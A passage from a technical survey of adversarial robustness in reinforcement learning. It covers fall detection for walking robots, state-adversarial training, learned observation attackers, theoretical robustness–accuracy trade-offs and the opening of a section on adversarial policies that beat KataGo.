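A robot that walks with bent knees has less far to fall, and one that trips into a tall obstacle can hit it sooner. But a robot that tips over slowly takes longer to fall than one in free fall. In most crashing runs, the robot is therefore probably already falling for much or all of the 25-step window.

The policy's inputs make a fall very easy to recognise. The first of the 24 observations listed in *BipedalWalker v2* is the body's angle, and the second is its rotation speed. A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever the body tilted too far might do nearly as well as the neural network, but Kang and colleagues did not test one.

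The safe windows make the task even easier because they are chosen at random and rarely show the hardest case for a detector, a robot that stumbles and recovers. If a safe run of 300 steps contains one 25-step stumble, a random window includes more than half of it only about 9% of the time. So the detector mostly has to tell a falling robot from one that is walking normally.

This probably also explains why the detectors work on crashes from other fuzzers. Kang and colleagues conclude that crashes share a common pattern of behaviour, whichever method found them. That pattern may simply be the fall. A fuzzer chooses the terrain on which the robot loses its balance, but the robot then falls in much the same way. The result would be more useful if it held for windows that end a second or two before the fall, when the robot is still upright and the causes can differ.

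As tested, the detectors give no advance warning, because each crash window ends at the crash. They might detect some falls from an earlier window, but the experiment didn't measure this.

### Fall predictors with a measured lead time

In *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot*, Mungai and Grizzle (2023) built lead time into the training of a fall predictor for a simulated standing robot that receives sudden shoves or slow pushes. They label a window as dangerous only if it occurs within a chosen time before a fall. A longer time gives earlier alarms but also trains the detector to raise false ones, because two shoves of nearly the same strength look alike at first even if only one of them topples the robot.

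They chose the longest time that kept both false alarms and missed falls at zero in training and validation. With both kinds of push, their two detectors gave average warnings of 0.50 and 0.65 seconds on test data, again without errors. Reflex movements that could prevent or soften a fall need about 0.2 seconds. A BipedalWalker detector that needed the whole 25-step window would warn too late for them.

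*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) connects a fall predictor to a recovery controller. The predictor scores the last quarter-second of movement about 40 times a second and hands over control when it predicts a fall. In 200 simulated pushes of Digit, a humanoid robot 1.6 metres tall, it gave an average warning of 1.17 seconds with no false alarms, and the recovery controller prevented 97% of the falls. The 97% figure is more informative than the predictor's accuracy, because alarms that come too late to prevent a fall don't raise it.

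The predictor also ran on the real Digit robot while it stood still, and raised an alarm after seven of 14 pushes. The recovery controller took over after each alarm, so nobody knows how many of those seven pushes would have caused falls. A robot walking over obstacles constantly leans and swings its body, which makes it harder to tell an early loss of balance from an ordinary step.

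## State-adversarial training: hardening policies against worst-case sensor errors

State-adversarial training hardens a policy against wrong observations. The repairs of ACAS Xu and the walking robot used crashes from unusual situations in which the policy still received accurate observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. In its early results, performance with accurate observations often held steady or rose. Later experiments, with stronger attackers and other tasks, were less favourable.

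### What the adversary can change

The adversary replaces the true state *s* with an observation *ŝ* from *B*(*s*), a small set of observations close to *s*. The policy chooses its action from *ŝ*, but the simulator computes the next state from *s*. For example, a GPS error might shift a car's apparent position by a metre without changing its real position, so the car may plan a route through a nearby wall.

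In the experiments, *B*(*s*) contains every observation in which each number is within ε of its true value. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ε is 0.075. Observations are normalised, usually to a standard deviation of 1, so each error is less than a tenth of the number's typical variation. For Atari games, where the policy sees the screen, ε is 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel.

A worst-case error does much more harm than a random one of the same size. Random noise within the limit lowered an ordinary Hopper policy's average reward from 3,168 to 2,915, while the strongest attack lowered it to 734. Ordinary sensor noise doesn't target the policy's weak points, so a worst-case standard is stricter than most robots need unless somebody tampers with their sensors.

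### A penalty for changing the action

Zhang and colleagues first prove a limit on the harm. If *R* is the largest possible reward or penalty for one step and γ is the discount factor, an attack can lower the expected return from any state by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × *R* × *D*

Here *D* is the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any observation the adversary could substitute. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of *D* is about 19,800*R*, while returns can only range from −100*R* to 100*R*, so the limit rules nothing out unless *D* is below about 1%. It is more useful as a guide to training, because it suggests reducing how much a small error can change the action.

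The training loss does this with an added penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + κ × Σₛ max D_KL( π(·|*s*) ‖ π(·|*ŝ*) )

The maximum is over all *ŝ* in *B*(*s*), and κ is the weight of the penalty. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is easier to compute than *D*. If the policy draws its action from a bell curve with mean μ and a fixed width σ, the divergence is

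(μ(*s*) − μ(*ŝ*))² / (2σ²)

Suppose σ is 0.2 and the policy's average throttle is 0.5 at the true state. The divergence is 0.5 if the worst allowed error raises that average to 0.7, but about 0.03 if the worst error raises it only to 0.55. The Atari policies take the action with the highest Q-value, so their penalty applies when an allowed error could bring another action's Q-value close to or above the best action's.

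Raising κ makes the policy respond less to small differences in its observations, including real ones. A policy that ignored its observations would have no penalty, but it couldn't balance a robot. In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of κ on Hopper. The clean reward was 3,705 at κ = 0.03, the best weight they found, and 1,436 at κ = 1.0.

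Finding the worst *ŝ* for each state is difficult because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the true observation, so an ordinary gradient search starting there never moves. One solution is to add random noise to the search. The other is convex relaxation, which calculates an upper bound on how far any allowed error could move the network's output. Training then reduces that bound.

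### Early results in locomotion and Atari

The table compares ordinary agents with agents hardened by convex relaxation. PPO, DDPG and DQN are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. "Attacked" is the average reward under the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2020.

| Task | Algorithm | Clean, ordinary | Clean, hardened | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
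| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 3,704 | 734 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | PPO | 4,620 | 4,487 | 914 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 6,401 | 884 | 4,690 |
| Ant (four legs) | DDPG | 1,487 | 2,254 | 142 | 1,820 |
| Hopper | DDPG | 3,302 | 3,128 | 606 | 1,202 |
| Walker2d | DDPG | 1,870 | 4,540 | 790 | 1,986 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | DDPG | −4.4 | −5.2 | −27.9 | −12.4 |
| Inverted pendulum | DDPG | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 |
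| Pong | DQN | 21 | 21 | −21 | 21 |
| Freeway | DQN | 34 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,308 | 1,235 | 56 | 1,232 |

Reward under attack rose in every row. Reward without an attack rose in four rows, stayed the same in two and fell in five. The clearest drop was in Freeway, where the hardened agent lost 12% of its score.

Some of the increases probably come from weak baselines. DDPG's clean reward on Walker2d more than doubled, but only to about the level that ordinary PPO reached on the same task. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an extra setting for the hardened agents, trying several values of κ while keeping the other settings the same. To check that the gain in robustness wasn't luck, they trained at least 15 PPO agents of each kind per task, and most of the hardened agents did better under attack.

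Simply attacking the policy during training worked much worse. When Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO on half of its training steps in Hopper, it earned a clean reward of 174 and an attacked reward of 42. In Pong, this kind of training lowered the clean score from 21 to 10 and left the attacked score at −21, the lowest possible.

Convex relaxation can also certify an individual action by showing that no sensor error within the limit could change it. In Pong and Freeway, it certified every action in the test runs, so no error within the limit could have changed those runs. In RoadRunner, it certified only 47.5% of actions.

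These figures don't measure how often the policies crash. In Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so a low average can mean either early falls or slow walking.

### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the 2020 attacks choose the most harmful error for the current step. A better adversary might accept less harm now to put the robot in a worse position later. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 how to train one. If the policy's weights are fixed, the policy and the simulator together form an ordinary Markov decision process for the adversary. The adversary's action is the error it adds to the observation, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the adversary, which needs to run the policy but doesn't need access to its weights or gradients.

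The next table gives results for ordinary and hardened PPO agents. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner.

| Task | Agent | Clean | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| | Hardened | 3,705 | 2,710 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| | Hardened | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
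| Ant | Ordinary | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| | Hardened | 4,292 | 4,986 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |
| | Hardened | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

Earlier attacks could make the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah agents stop. The learned adversary made them run backwards, which earns a negative reward. It also lowered the hardened agents' reward under attack by 26% on Ant, 21% on Walker2d, 8% on HalfCheetah and 5% on Hopper. The earlier figures had therefore overestimated the hardened agents' robustness, although these agents still did far better than the ordinary ones. Any such figure is only an upper limit on robustness, because an untried attack might do more damage.

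Hardening also greatly reduced the clean reward on the two added tasks, by 25% on Ant and 49% on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary agent with random noise in every observation still earned about 50% more reward than the hardened agent with no noise. If random sensor noise is the only concern, the ordinary agent is the better choice on HalfCheetah, but the hardened one is better on Hopper and Walker2d.

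### Training against a learned adversary

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained the policy against the learned adversary, alternating updates between the two. They also gave the policy a memory, because a false observation that looks normal on its own can be inconsistent with the policy's recent observations and actions.

A small grid world shows why smoothing a neural network isn't always enough. The agent uses no neural network and follows the best possible route to a goal, but an adversary that can shift the agent's apparent position by one square repeatedly makes it walk into a trap. A controller with a memory of only eight internal states reaches the goal almost every time under the same attack.

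The best agents combined the learned adversary, the memory and the penalty on changed actions. The next table compares them with the ordinary agents in the previous table. If a share *q* of runs faces the worst attack and the rest are clean, hardening raises the average reward only when *q* exceeds

*q*\* = *C* / (*C* + *G*)

where *C* is the loss in clean reward and *G* is the gain under attack.

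| Task | Clean, combined method | Attacked, combined method | *q*\* for penalty alone | *q*\* for combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 | 1,772 | No clean loss | No clean loss |
| Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,239 | No clean loss | 23% |
| Ant | 5,359 | 3,765 | 29% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 4,806 | 49% | 15% |

On HalfCheetah, the penalty alone is worthwhile only if an attacker interferes with at least about half of all runs. The combined method lowers that threshold to about one run in seven. The calculation counts only reward, so a user who cares much more about avoiding falls than about speed would accept hardening at a lower rate of attack.

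Part of the combined method's advantage may come from longer training. The hardened agents had a higher clean reward than ordinary agents that also had a memory on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but the hardened agents trained for 5 million steps on those tasks and the ordinary agents for 2 million. On Ant, where both trained for 10 million steps, the hardened agent's clean reward was 6% lower.

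Clean reward also varied widely during training. One Hopper agent had a clean reward of 3,440 after a fifth of its training, 1,161 after two-fifths and 3,569 after four-fifths. A single final score can therefore make hardening look harmful or helpful, depending on when training stopped. Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect of random variation between runs by training 21 agents for each method and reporting the one with median robustness.

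### Testing with 2,328 attackers

The strength of a learned adversary depends on how well it was trained. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (September 2026) tested each hardened agent against 2,328 learned attackers. By their count, they used 6 to 14 times more attacker configurations (choices of settings such as the attacker's learning rate) than prior work.

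They also tested whether the best attacker settings transfer from one agent to another. They ran 432 attacker configurations against six hardened agents and listed the strongest 5%, about 22 configurations, for each agent. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of configurations on both divided by the number on either. The overlap was low, so settings that work well against one agent often fail against another. A researcher who tunes an attacker on an old method and reuses it on a new one may make the new method look more robust than it is.

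Averaging over attackers can also mislead. In one comparison of five agents, an agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers had a higher mean and median reward than one that never did. Andam and colleagues instead report the lowest reward under any attacker and the average reward under the most damaging few per cent of them.

Their own hardening method, Advis, avoids training an adversary or collecting attacked runs. It uses convex relaxation to calculate how far an attacker could lower the probability of each good action or raise that of each bad one. It then reweights ordinary training runs to estimate the return under attack:

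weight = ∏ₜ π_worst(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) / π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)

If a run contains three good actions and an attacker could lower the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.4, the weight is 0.8³, or 0.51, so the run's return counts about half as much. Over 100 such steps the weight would be practically zero, so Advis uses short stretches of each run and increases ε gradually during training.

The table gives clean reward and then the lowest reward under any attacker.

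| Method | How it hardens the policy | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | The 2020 penalty on changed actions | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | Minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | The 2021 alternating training, without memory or penalty | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
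| PA-ATLA | Alternating training with an adversary that targets actions | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | Trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | Reweights ordinary runs | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis has the highest worst-case reward on all three tasks, though it leads Radial by only 2% on HalfCheetah. Its clean reward on Hopper is the lowest of the six methods, 27% below SA-Reg's. WocaR-RL has the highest clean reward on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the lowest worst-case reward on both. This looks like a trade-off between clean and attacked performance, but the comparison includes no ordinary agent, so it doesn't show how much each method reduces clean reward.

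On Walker2d, the choice between Advis and SA-Reg depends on how cautious the user is. Advis does better on average against roughly the worst 2% of attackers (about 47). SA-Reg does better when the average includes more attackers, and its clean reward is a third higher.

SA-ATLA's worst-case reward is much lower here than in the 2021 paper, which reported 2,170 on HalfCheetah and 2,213 on Walker2d. More thorough attacks are a likely reason, but Andam and colleagues also rewrote the code, used a newer version of the simulator and trained for 2 million steps instead of 5 million. They report that the original code for the 2020 penalty had an error in its noisy gradient search, and that later projects copied the error. The hardened agents in the table of early results used convex relaxation instead, so this error shouldn't affect them.

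Even these tests may miss rare failures. For each attacker, Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of results. If they averaged individual episodes this way, an attack that made the robot fall in one run in five would hardly change the reported reward.

### Limiting attacks to protect clean reward

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) try to preserve clean reward by weakening attacks where errors are most dangerous. A robot in an open field can recover from a badly wrong observation, but the same error on a narrow bridge may make crossing impossible. If the bridge is the only route, a policy that faces full-strength attacks there never gets a successful attempt to learn from.

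Their rule requires every attack to leave a share α of the achievable reward within reach. If *Q*_clean is the best return possible without an attack and *Q*_worst is the best possible under the strongest attack, a policy adapted to the permitted attack must still be able to earn at least

*Q*_worst + α(*Q*_clean − *Q*_worst)

With *Q*_clean = 100, *Q*_worst = 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must still allow a return of at least 68. At α = 0 the rule allows the strongest attack, and at α = 1 it allows only attacks that do not lower the return of a well-adapted policy. In a small grid world with traps, a standard robust planning method became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, but with α = 0.3 the planner reached the goal.

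Nobody knows the best possible returns for a neural policy, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with a network that takes the attack size as input and predicts the return of a slightly older copy of the policy. At each step, the method tests 40 attack sizes and finds the largest that satisfies the rule. It then draws the actual size at random, with a 1% chance of exceeding that limit.

They started with a trained HalfCheetah agent and fine-tuned it under attack for 30 million steps. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Agents trained on uniformly random strengths were robust over a wider range. The agent with α = 0.6 did better than all of these agents at every attack strength in the main test and had a higher clean reward. Under two other kinds of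 attack, some specialised agents were slightly better at particular strengths.

This evidence is promising but limited to one task and three training runs per setting. Because attack strength is drawn from an exponential distribution with a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, most training attacks are mild, and the average is about 22% of the limit. The benefit may therefore come partly from mixing many weak attacks with a few strong ones, rather than from adapting the strength to each state. Training with the same distribution but a fixed limit would separate the two explanations. The tests also used random noise and simple gradient attacks rather than learned adversaries, so they may overestimate robustness in the way Andam and colleagues describe.

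### Natural changes of input

All these methods define robustness as resistance to small errors. Ezgi Korkmaz challenges this definition in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), finding that adversarially trained policies can be weaker than ordinary ones when their input changes in natural ways.

State-adversarial training doesn't protect against many such changes, because they lie far outside *B*(*s*). In Atari, the adversary can change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, but making the screen 10% brighter changes a medium-grey pixel by about 13. The penalty on changed actions doesn't cover changes that large, so a policy could fail even if every action were certified.

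That explains why hardening might not help, but not why it would make a policy worse. The policy may become specialised to the errors it was trained on. Schott and colleagues saw this in agents trained at a single attack strength, although they varied only the size of the error, not its kind. In the 2021 random-noise results, hardening helped on Hopper and Walker2d but not on Ant or HalfCheetah, and the noise stayed within the limit used in training.

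Andam and colleagues cite Korkmaz's work as an analysis of how adversarial training affects policies, but their main tests use only small, bounded errors. Testing the six methods against learned attackers took about 8,300 processor-hours per task. Adding tests with natural changes, such as a brighter screen or a tilted camera, would take little computation by comparison because they require no attacker.

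## Must robustness cost clean performance? The theoretical results

State-adversarial training raised clean reward on some tasks and nearly halved it on HalfCheetah. A loss like that could mean the training method was poor, or that no robust policy could have done better. Experiments can't easily separate these explanations, because someone could still find a better method. Several theorems address the question, first for classifiers and then for policies.

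### A task where robust classifiers must lose accuracy

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly no matter what error an attacker adds, within a size limit. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. The label *y* is +1 or −1. One reliable feature equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Each of many weak features follows a bell curve with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

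Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature gives the right label 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label moves this average across zero, so its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift is far too small to flip the reliable feature, so with *p* = 0.95, a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

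Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can get the best of both. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − *d*, and the attacker can shift each feature by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ *d* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19%.

The 19% limit comes from inputs on which the reliable feature and the weak features indicate different labels. In 5% of clean inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak ones together indicate the right label. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most one in five of these inputs wrong, so it must follow the weak features on at least four in five. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look just like these, except that the reliable feature is now right. The classifier follows the reliable feature on at most a fifth of them, so it gets at most 19% of all inputs right.

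Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the limit from 19% to 95%. By the break-even formula used for the hardened robots, this trade is worthwhile once an attacker interferes with about 5% of inputs (4/(4 + 76)). More training data wouldn't remove the conflict, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

### The reply from separated data

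*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that real images don't have this problem. It calls data *r*-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2*r* apart. A classifier that picks the class nearest to the input is then right even when the input is changed by less than *r*, because the changed input is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other.

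They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the smallest distance between training images with different labels, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

| Image set | Usual attack size | Distance needed | Smallest distance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
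| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The classes in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed aren't separated, because their bell curves overlap and the same input can occur with either label. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification isn't intrinsic.

Their measurements don't fully support this. A finite sample from the constructed task would also pass the separation test. Among 100,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest two with different labels would differ by about 4 in some feature, roughly 70 times the attack size, but the 19% limit would still apply to new inputs. Separation in a finite set of images guarantees that some classifier is robust on those images. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn a classifier that works on other images. Yang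 and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, though they expect very similar images with different labels to be rare.

Their experiments give better evidence that training methods cause part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%. The hardened network reached about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43.5% on new ones, so its robustness mostly failed to generalise. On SVHN, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to a hardening method called TRADES. Clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, and the remaining gap could come from the training method or from robustness itself. The loss also depended on network size. With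 the strongest TRADES setting on MNIST, a small network lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy and a larger one lost none.

Too little training data is another possible cause. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues) shows that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, even for a simple data distribution. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of data. But more data doesn't necessarily close the gap between hardened and ordinary networks. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when the set was large.

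### No single best policy under attack

Zhang and colleagues prove that under the strongest observation attack, there may be no policy that is best in every state. The proof covers stationary policies that choose an action, possibly at random, from the current observation alone.

Their example has three states arranged in a circle. In each state, the policy can stay or move to the next one. It earns one point for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a policy that earns a point at every step has a return of 100. The attacker can make any state look like any other.

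The next table gives the return from each starting state. The rows for policies that stay 90% or 99% of the time extend the example.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best ordinary policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay 90% of the time | 61 | 66 | 63 |
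| Stay 99% of the time | 43 | 85 | 71 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The best ordinary policy moves on from state 1 and stays in the other two. The attacker shows the policy state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is anywhere else, so the policy always takes the wrong action. The last five policies ignore their observations, so the attack can't affect them.

To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must stay whenever it is in either one, whatever state it observes. Since it might observe any of the three states there, it must always stay, and then it earns nothing from state 1. A policy that chooses by coin toss earns 50 from state 1. No policy can therefore match the best result from every starting state, and an engineer has to decide which starting states matter most.

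The example depends on the policy having no memory. A policy that remembered whether its last action earned a point could stay at first and move on only after a step without a point. From state 1, it would earn nothing on the first step and a point on every later step, for a return of 99. From the other two states it would earn 100, so the conflict would shrink to one point.

### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

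Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They consider policies with a finite number of actions and assume that no allowed error changes which action is best. If ε is the largest error and *Q*\* gives the return of each action under optimal play afterwards, the assumption is

argmaxₐ *Q*\*(*ŝ*, *a*) = argmaxₐ *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and every *ŝ* within ε of *s*

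They call this the consistency assumption. If it holds, the best ordinary policy takes the same action with or without the attack, so its return under attack equals its clean return. No other policy can exceed that return, so the best ordinary policy is also the best robust policy, and hardening doesn't have to reduce clean performance. The three-state example breaks the assumption because the attacker can make state 1 look like state 2, where a different action is best.

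If the ideal policy is robust, the vulnerability of trained networks must come from how they differ from it. Li and colleagues show that a network can be vulnerable even when the average error in its Q-values is small. Suppose a network picks the wrong action only in narrow strips of states, each 0.001 wide and 0.1 apart. It is wrong in 1% of states, so its clean performance may be excellent, but an attacker who can shift the observation by 0.05 can always reach a strip. Li and colleagues therefore train the network to reduce its largest errors, not just the average.

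Scores in the Atari game Freeway support these theoretical results. The 2020 hardening method lowered the clean score from 34 to 30, but an agent trained by Li and colleagues scored 33.3 without an attack and 33.2 with one, so most of the earlier loss was avoidable. Changing each pixel by one brightness level rarely makes a screen look like one that calls for a different move, so the consistency assumption is plausible in this game.

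### Testing the assumption at the braking point

The assumption that the best action is the same for any two states less than ε apart can't strictly hold for a car that must sometimes brake. The car's distance to an obstacle varies continuously, so steps smaller than ε connect any distance to any other, and the best action would have to be the same at every distance. The assumption can hold exactly only if gaps separate the states that need different actions, which is the policy version of separated data.

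Li and colleagues prove that the exceptions lie within about ε of a tie between actions or a jump in the Q-values, and estimate that their volume shrinks like ε to the power of the number of state variables. That estimate fits isolated points. But in a graph of distance against speed, the states where braking becomes necessary form a curve, and the area of the band around it shrinks only in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.01 in a unit square, the band around a curve of length 1 covers about 2% of the area, rather than the 0.01% given by ε². Volume is also a poor measure of how often the exceptions matter, since a car has to cross this band every time it approaches an obstacle.

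Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and can slow down by 8 m/s every second, which gives a braking distance of 25 m. It loses one point for each metre it stops short of a barrier and 100 points for hitting it. Once it starts braking, it brakes fully until it stops. Its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 m.

| Policy | Accurate sensor | Reads 1 m too far | Reads 1 m too near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake when the sensor reads 25 m | 0 | −100 | −1 |
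| Brake when the sensor reads 26 m | −1 | 0 | −2 |

If the sensor reads 1 m too far, the first policy starts braking at 24 m and hits the barrier at 4 m/s. Every policy with a perfect clean score has this weakness, because it must keep going at any reading above 25 m. Robustness does lower clean performance here, but only by one point. Memory alone wouldn't help, since readings that are always 1 m too long are consistent with one another.

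The result changes if stopping too far forward is no worse than stopping short, as when a bus stops at a painted mark. If each metre in either direction loses one point, braking at a reading of 25 m loses nothing with an accurate sensor and at most one point otherwise. Braking at any other reading would increase both the loss with an accurate sensor and the worst-case loss. The best ordinary policy is therefore also the best robust policy, even though a small sensor error can change the best action.

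So consistency is enough to avoid a trade-off, but it isn't necessary. The trade-off depends on how much a policy loses by taking the action that suits a nearby state.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, replace the assumption with a new definition of the attacker, who may only show the policy states that have the same best action as the true state. They argue that this makes a negligible difference in complex tasks. For the car at the barrier, it rules out the error that causes the collision, but real sensor errors aren't limited this way.

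The theorem also doesn't cover continuous actions such as joint torques. The best torque usually changes slightly whenever the robot's position does, so strict consistency would fail almost everywhere. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the clean losses on HalfCheetah were avoidable. A later method with memory and a learned adversary is better evidence that they were, because it reduced the loss from 49% to 13%.

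### Checking a particular controller

An engineer can test whether a controller's task has this conflict:

1. Set ε from the errors that the real sensors make, or from what an attacker could plausibly do.
2. Collect states from runs under attack as well as ordinary runs, because an attacker can steer the system towards dangerous boundaries.
3. For each state, find the best action there and the best action at each observation within ε.
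4. Where these differ, measure how much return the wrong action loses.

For the best ordinary policy, the total loss under attack is the expected sum of the losses at each step:

loss = E Σₜ γᵗ [ max *Q*\*(*s*ₜ, ·) − *Q*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

The states *s*ₜ come from the attacked run, and *a*ₜ is the action the policy takes there. If an attacker can cause 15 wrong actions in a run, and each reduces the reward by at most 0.02 points, the total loss is at most 0.3 points. If a hardened policy loses much more clean reward than that, the cause is probably poor training. In the barrier example, a single wrong action can reduce the reward by 100 points.

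This would be convenient to try on ACAS Xu, because its lookup table stores a score for every advisory. For most policies, the engineer would have to restore a simulator to the same state, try both actions and continue each run with the best policy available. The result is only an estimate, and it may be misleading if that policy is weak.

An action that convex relaxation certifies can still be wrong. For example, a driving policy that always brakes would have 100% of its actions certified. The share of a network's actions that can be certified therefore doesn't show whether robustness must reduce clean performance.

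A large loss under attack also doesn't mean that robustness requires a large loss of clean performance. Preventing the collision at the barrier lowers clean performance by only one point. With a sensor accurate to 10 cm, the safety margin could shrink to 10 cm and the loss of clean performance to 0.1 points.

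## KataGo: adversarial training of a superhuman Go program

In the braking example, robustness lowered clean performance because the policy couldn't fully rely on its sensor. But in Go, both players see the whole board, and a perfect player would win from any winning position against any opponent, so robustness doesn't have to reduce playing strength. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) therefore treats Go as a favourable place to test hardening. It examines three defences for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, and reports that newly trained attackers beat all three.

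### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties. When a group has no liberties left, it comes off the board.

KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then searches through possible continuations by building a tree of positions, one position at a time. To decide where to add the next one, it starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move *c* with the highest value of

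*V*(*c*) + α × *P*(*c*) × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *N*(*c*))

*V*(*c*) is the average win estimate over the positions already examined after move *c*, and *P*(*c*) is the probability the network gives that move. *N* is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, *N*(*c*) is the number after move *c*, and α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the moves that look worst for KataGo.

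Suppose α is 1 and the tree has 101 positions. Move A has a win estimate of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 80 positions after it, so its total is 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/81, or 0.66. Move B has a win estimate of 0.50, a probability of 0.2 and nine positions after it, so its total is 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/10, or 0.70. The search looks at B next, even though A has the higher win estimate. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

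Each trip down the search tree is a visit, so the number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. With one visit, it plays from the network's move probabilities alone. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network needs 64 visits to exceed the highest rating any human has reached.

### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They released the first results in 2022. Their adversary played many games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Its network had about 1 million parameters, compared with 47 million for KataGo's.

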